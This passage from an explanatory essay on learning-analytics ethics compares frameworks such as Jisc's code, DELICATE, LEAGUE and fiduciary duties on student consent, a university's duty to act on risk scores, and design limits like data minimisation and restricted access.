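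Slade and Prinsloo accept that this duty has limits, and that a university may decide not to act if the benefit would be small or the money would do more good elsewhere. Prinsloo and Slade compare the choice to triage, in which hospital staff decide which patients to treat first. An adviser with time for 50 calls and a list of 120 students has to choose between those at greatest risk and those a call is most likely to help. Neither the score nor the threshold settles this, and a university that ranks students by score alone has chosen those at greatest risk, perhaps without discussing it.

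Acting also has to mean more than sending a message. In the early-alert case, the software runs once a week and counts the log-in indicator only after seven days without a log-in. If that indicator takes a student past 60, the adviser's message may arrive 16 days after her last log-in and still meet the 48-hour deadline. Trials of automatic emails found little benefit, so a university could follow the rule every week without helping anyone.

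The duty to act can partly be reconciled with consent. Under Jisc's code, a university normally asks a student's permission for a particular intervention, unless legal or safeguarding reasons rule out a refusal. Its duty is then to offer help, which the student may decline. This does not settle whether she may refuse to be scored, because the university cannot know whom to offer help until it has scored everyone. Jones would let her withhold some of the data before the scoring.

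Some scholars would replace a collection of separate rules with a single fiduciary relationship. A fiduciary must put another person's interests first because that person depends on them, as a patient depends on a doctor or an heir on a trustee. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that universities owe students fiduciary duties in handling their data. Universities would have to act in students' best interests but could also pursue other aims. Like Rubel and Jones, the article rejects collecting data merely because they might be relevant.

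A fiduciary duty to students would shift the burden of justification to the university. It could not defend a harmful use of data by pointing to a consent form, and it would have to examine what its vendors gain. Jones describes Piazza, a course question-and-answer tool used by more than 750,000 students. The company used students' information, such as their majors and internships, to build a recruitment service and sold employers access to it. Some students may have welcomed the job offers, but a university acting as a fiduciary would have had to ask whether the arrangement served its students before requiring them to use the tool.

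A duty of loyalty to students does not settle who decides what their interests are. A doctor needs a patient's consent, but a trustee managing a child's money does not need the child's. A university that saw itself as a trustee might score every student for her own good and not let her refuse. Because nearly all students are adults, the doctor is the better model, and the university would need students' consent as well as owing them loyalty.

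### Where the frameworks agree and conflict

All of these proposals would require the university to tell Leila that the score exists. Those that address errors would also let her dispute mistakes such as a faulty attendance record. These two changes alone would go beyond what many universities do now. The table shows how far the frameworks differ on refusing and on helping.

| Framework | May a student refuse? | Must the university help? | What it leaves undecided |
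|---|---|---|---|
| Six principles | Yes, for personalised support, once she knows the consequences, but not for reporting to regulators or funders | Usually, unless resources would do more good elsewhere | Whether graduation rates, disadvantaged students or income come first |
| DELICATE | Consent is one of its eight headings | Not among its headings | What to do about a student at risk |
| Jisc's code | Normally, when staff propose an intervention | It must specify when it should intervene | How much benefit justifies the monitoring |
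| Consent dashboard | Yes, for each use of data, unless the university justifies an override | Not addressed | Which overrides are justified |
| Fiduciary duties | Depends on whether the model is a doctor or a trustee | Yes, where this serves the student | Who judges her interests |
| LEAGUE | She can question the score but has no stated right to refuse it | The system must show a benefit | When a committee should reject a system |

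The frameworks also conflict over sensitive data. Jisc's code requires a university to get students' consent before it collects or uses their ethnicity for analytics, while LEAGUE requires a check for bias between groups. If many students withhold their ethnicity, the university cannot do the check well, and the Michigan results suggest that some groups would be much less likely to respond to a consent request. The university could keep ethnicity separate from the score and use it only for the check, but Jisc's code would still require consent.

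### Whether adopting a code changes practice

No published study appears to have compared what a university did with student data before and after it adopted a code. Some universities have adopted codes. Teesside University's *Learner Analytics Code of Practice* (2022) draws directly on Jisc's code. Sheffield Hallam University promises in its *Learning Analytics for Students and Code of Conduct* to use analytics to help students achieve their goals and to improve teaching. These documents record intentions, and a university may have written down what it was already doing.

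There are some reasons to doubt how much these frameworks would change. *Beyond Compliance* cites a case study of a student-success system in which staff handled privacy inconsistently, and says this can happen even where institutions consider themselves compliant. In 2017 Prinsloo and Slade found it unclear who would check the ethics of learning analytics, since the work often falls outside what research review boards cover. LEAGUE has an ethics committee or review board lead ethics by design, but Jones reports that American boards often treat analytics as routine evaluation and do not review it.

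Researchers could test a code by counting, before and after its adoption, how many staff can open a named student's log, how many types of data the score uses, how many old scores remain on the system and how many deletion requests the university grants. If none of these numbers changed, the code probably had little effect on the monitoring itself.

### Building the limits into the system

Universities could also put some of these principles into the software, so that following them depends less on each member of staff.

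**Collecting less.** Jisc tells universities to keep data to the minimum needed to deliver the purpose reliably. The early-alert system needs only a yes-or-no record of whether a student has logged in during the past seven days, not which pages she opened or at what hour. The university could go further by running last year's records through the system with and without log-ins, and dropping the indicator if the two lists of flagged students were nearly identical. The software could also stop using log-ins once two assignments were due and marks were available.

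One student in the Michigan survey asked, "what would happen after my data is used for its primary purpose?" Under Slade and Prinsloo's third principle, the university would have decided in advance when to delete the data. Jisc also says universities should delete or anonymise analytics data at a student's request, apart from specified records such as grades. But a student may need a score to challenge a decision, and the university needs old scores to check for bias. It could keep each score until the deadline for appeals and then keep only totals for each group. Totals for small groups would need care, because Jisc warns that combining data sources can reveal who people are.

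**Limiting access.** The adviser needs to see the score and the indicators behind it, but a lecturer about to mark the student's essay does not, and neither does the office that investigates misconduct. Jones gives an example of a more fine-grained limit, in which lecturers may see a student's LMS activity but not her IP address. Slade and Prinsloo would also tell students who has access to each set of data, which would let them notice when more people gained access.

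In the early-alert case, the adviser sees the score before the student does, and the student may never see it. The software could instead send the student her score and the reasons for it, such as two missing assignments and 70 per cent attendance, and give her two days to respond before alerting the adviser. She could correct a mistake, explain that she was working offline or ask for a call. This would be closer to an approach Slade and Prinsloo endorse, in which students help to interpret their own data.

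A student who has stopped logging in may never see the message, and in the German trial of warning emails, inactive students did not respond. The adviser would still have to contact anyone who did not reply, preferably by phone. The two-day wait gives students some control over who learns that they are struggling, but it also delays help for those in the most trouble. A university could find out how much the delay matters by randomly varying it, though none seems to have done so.
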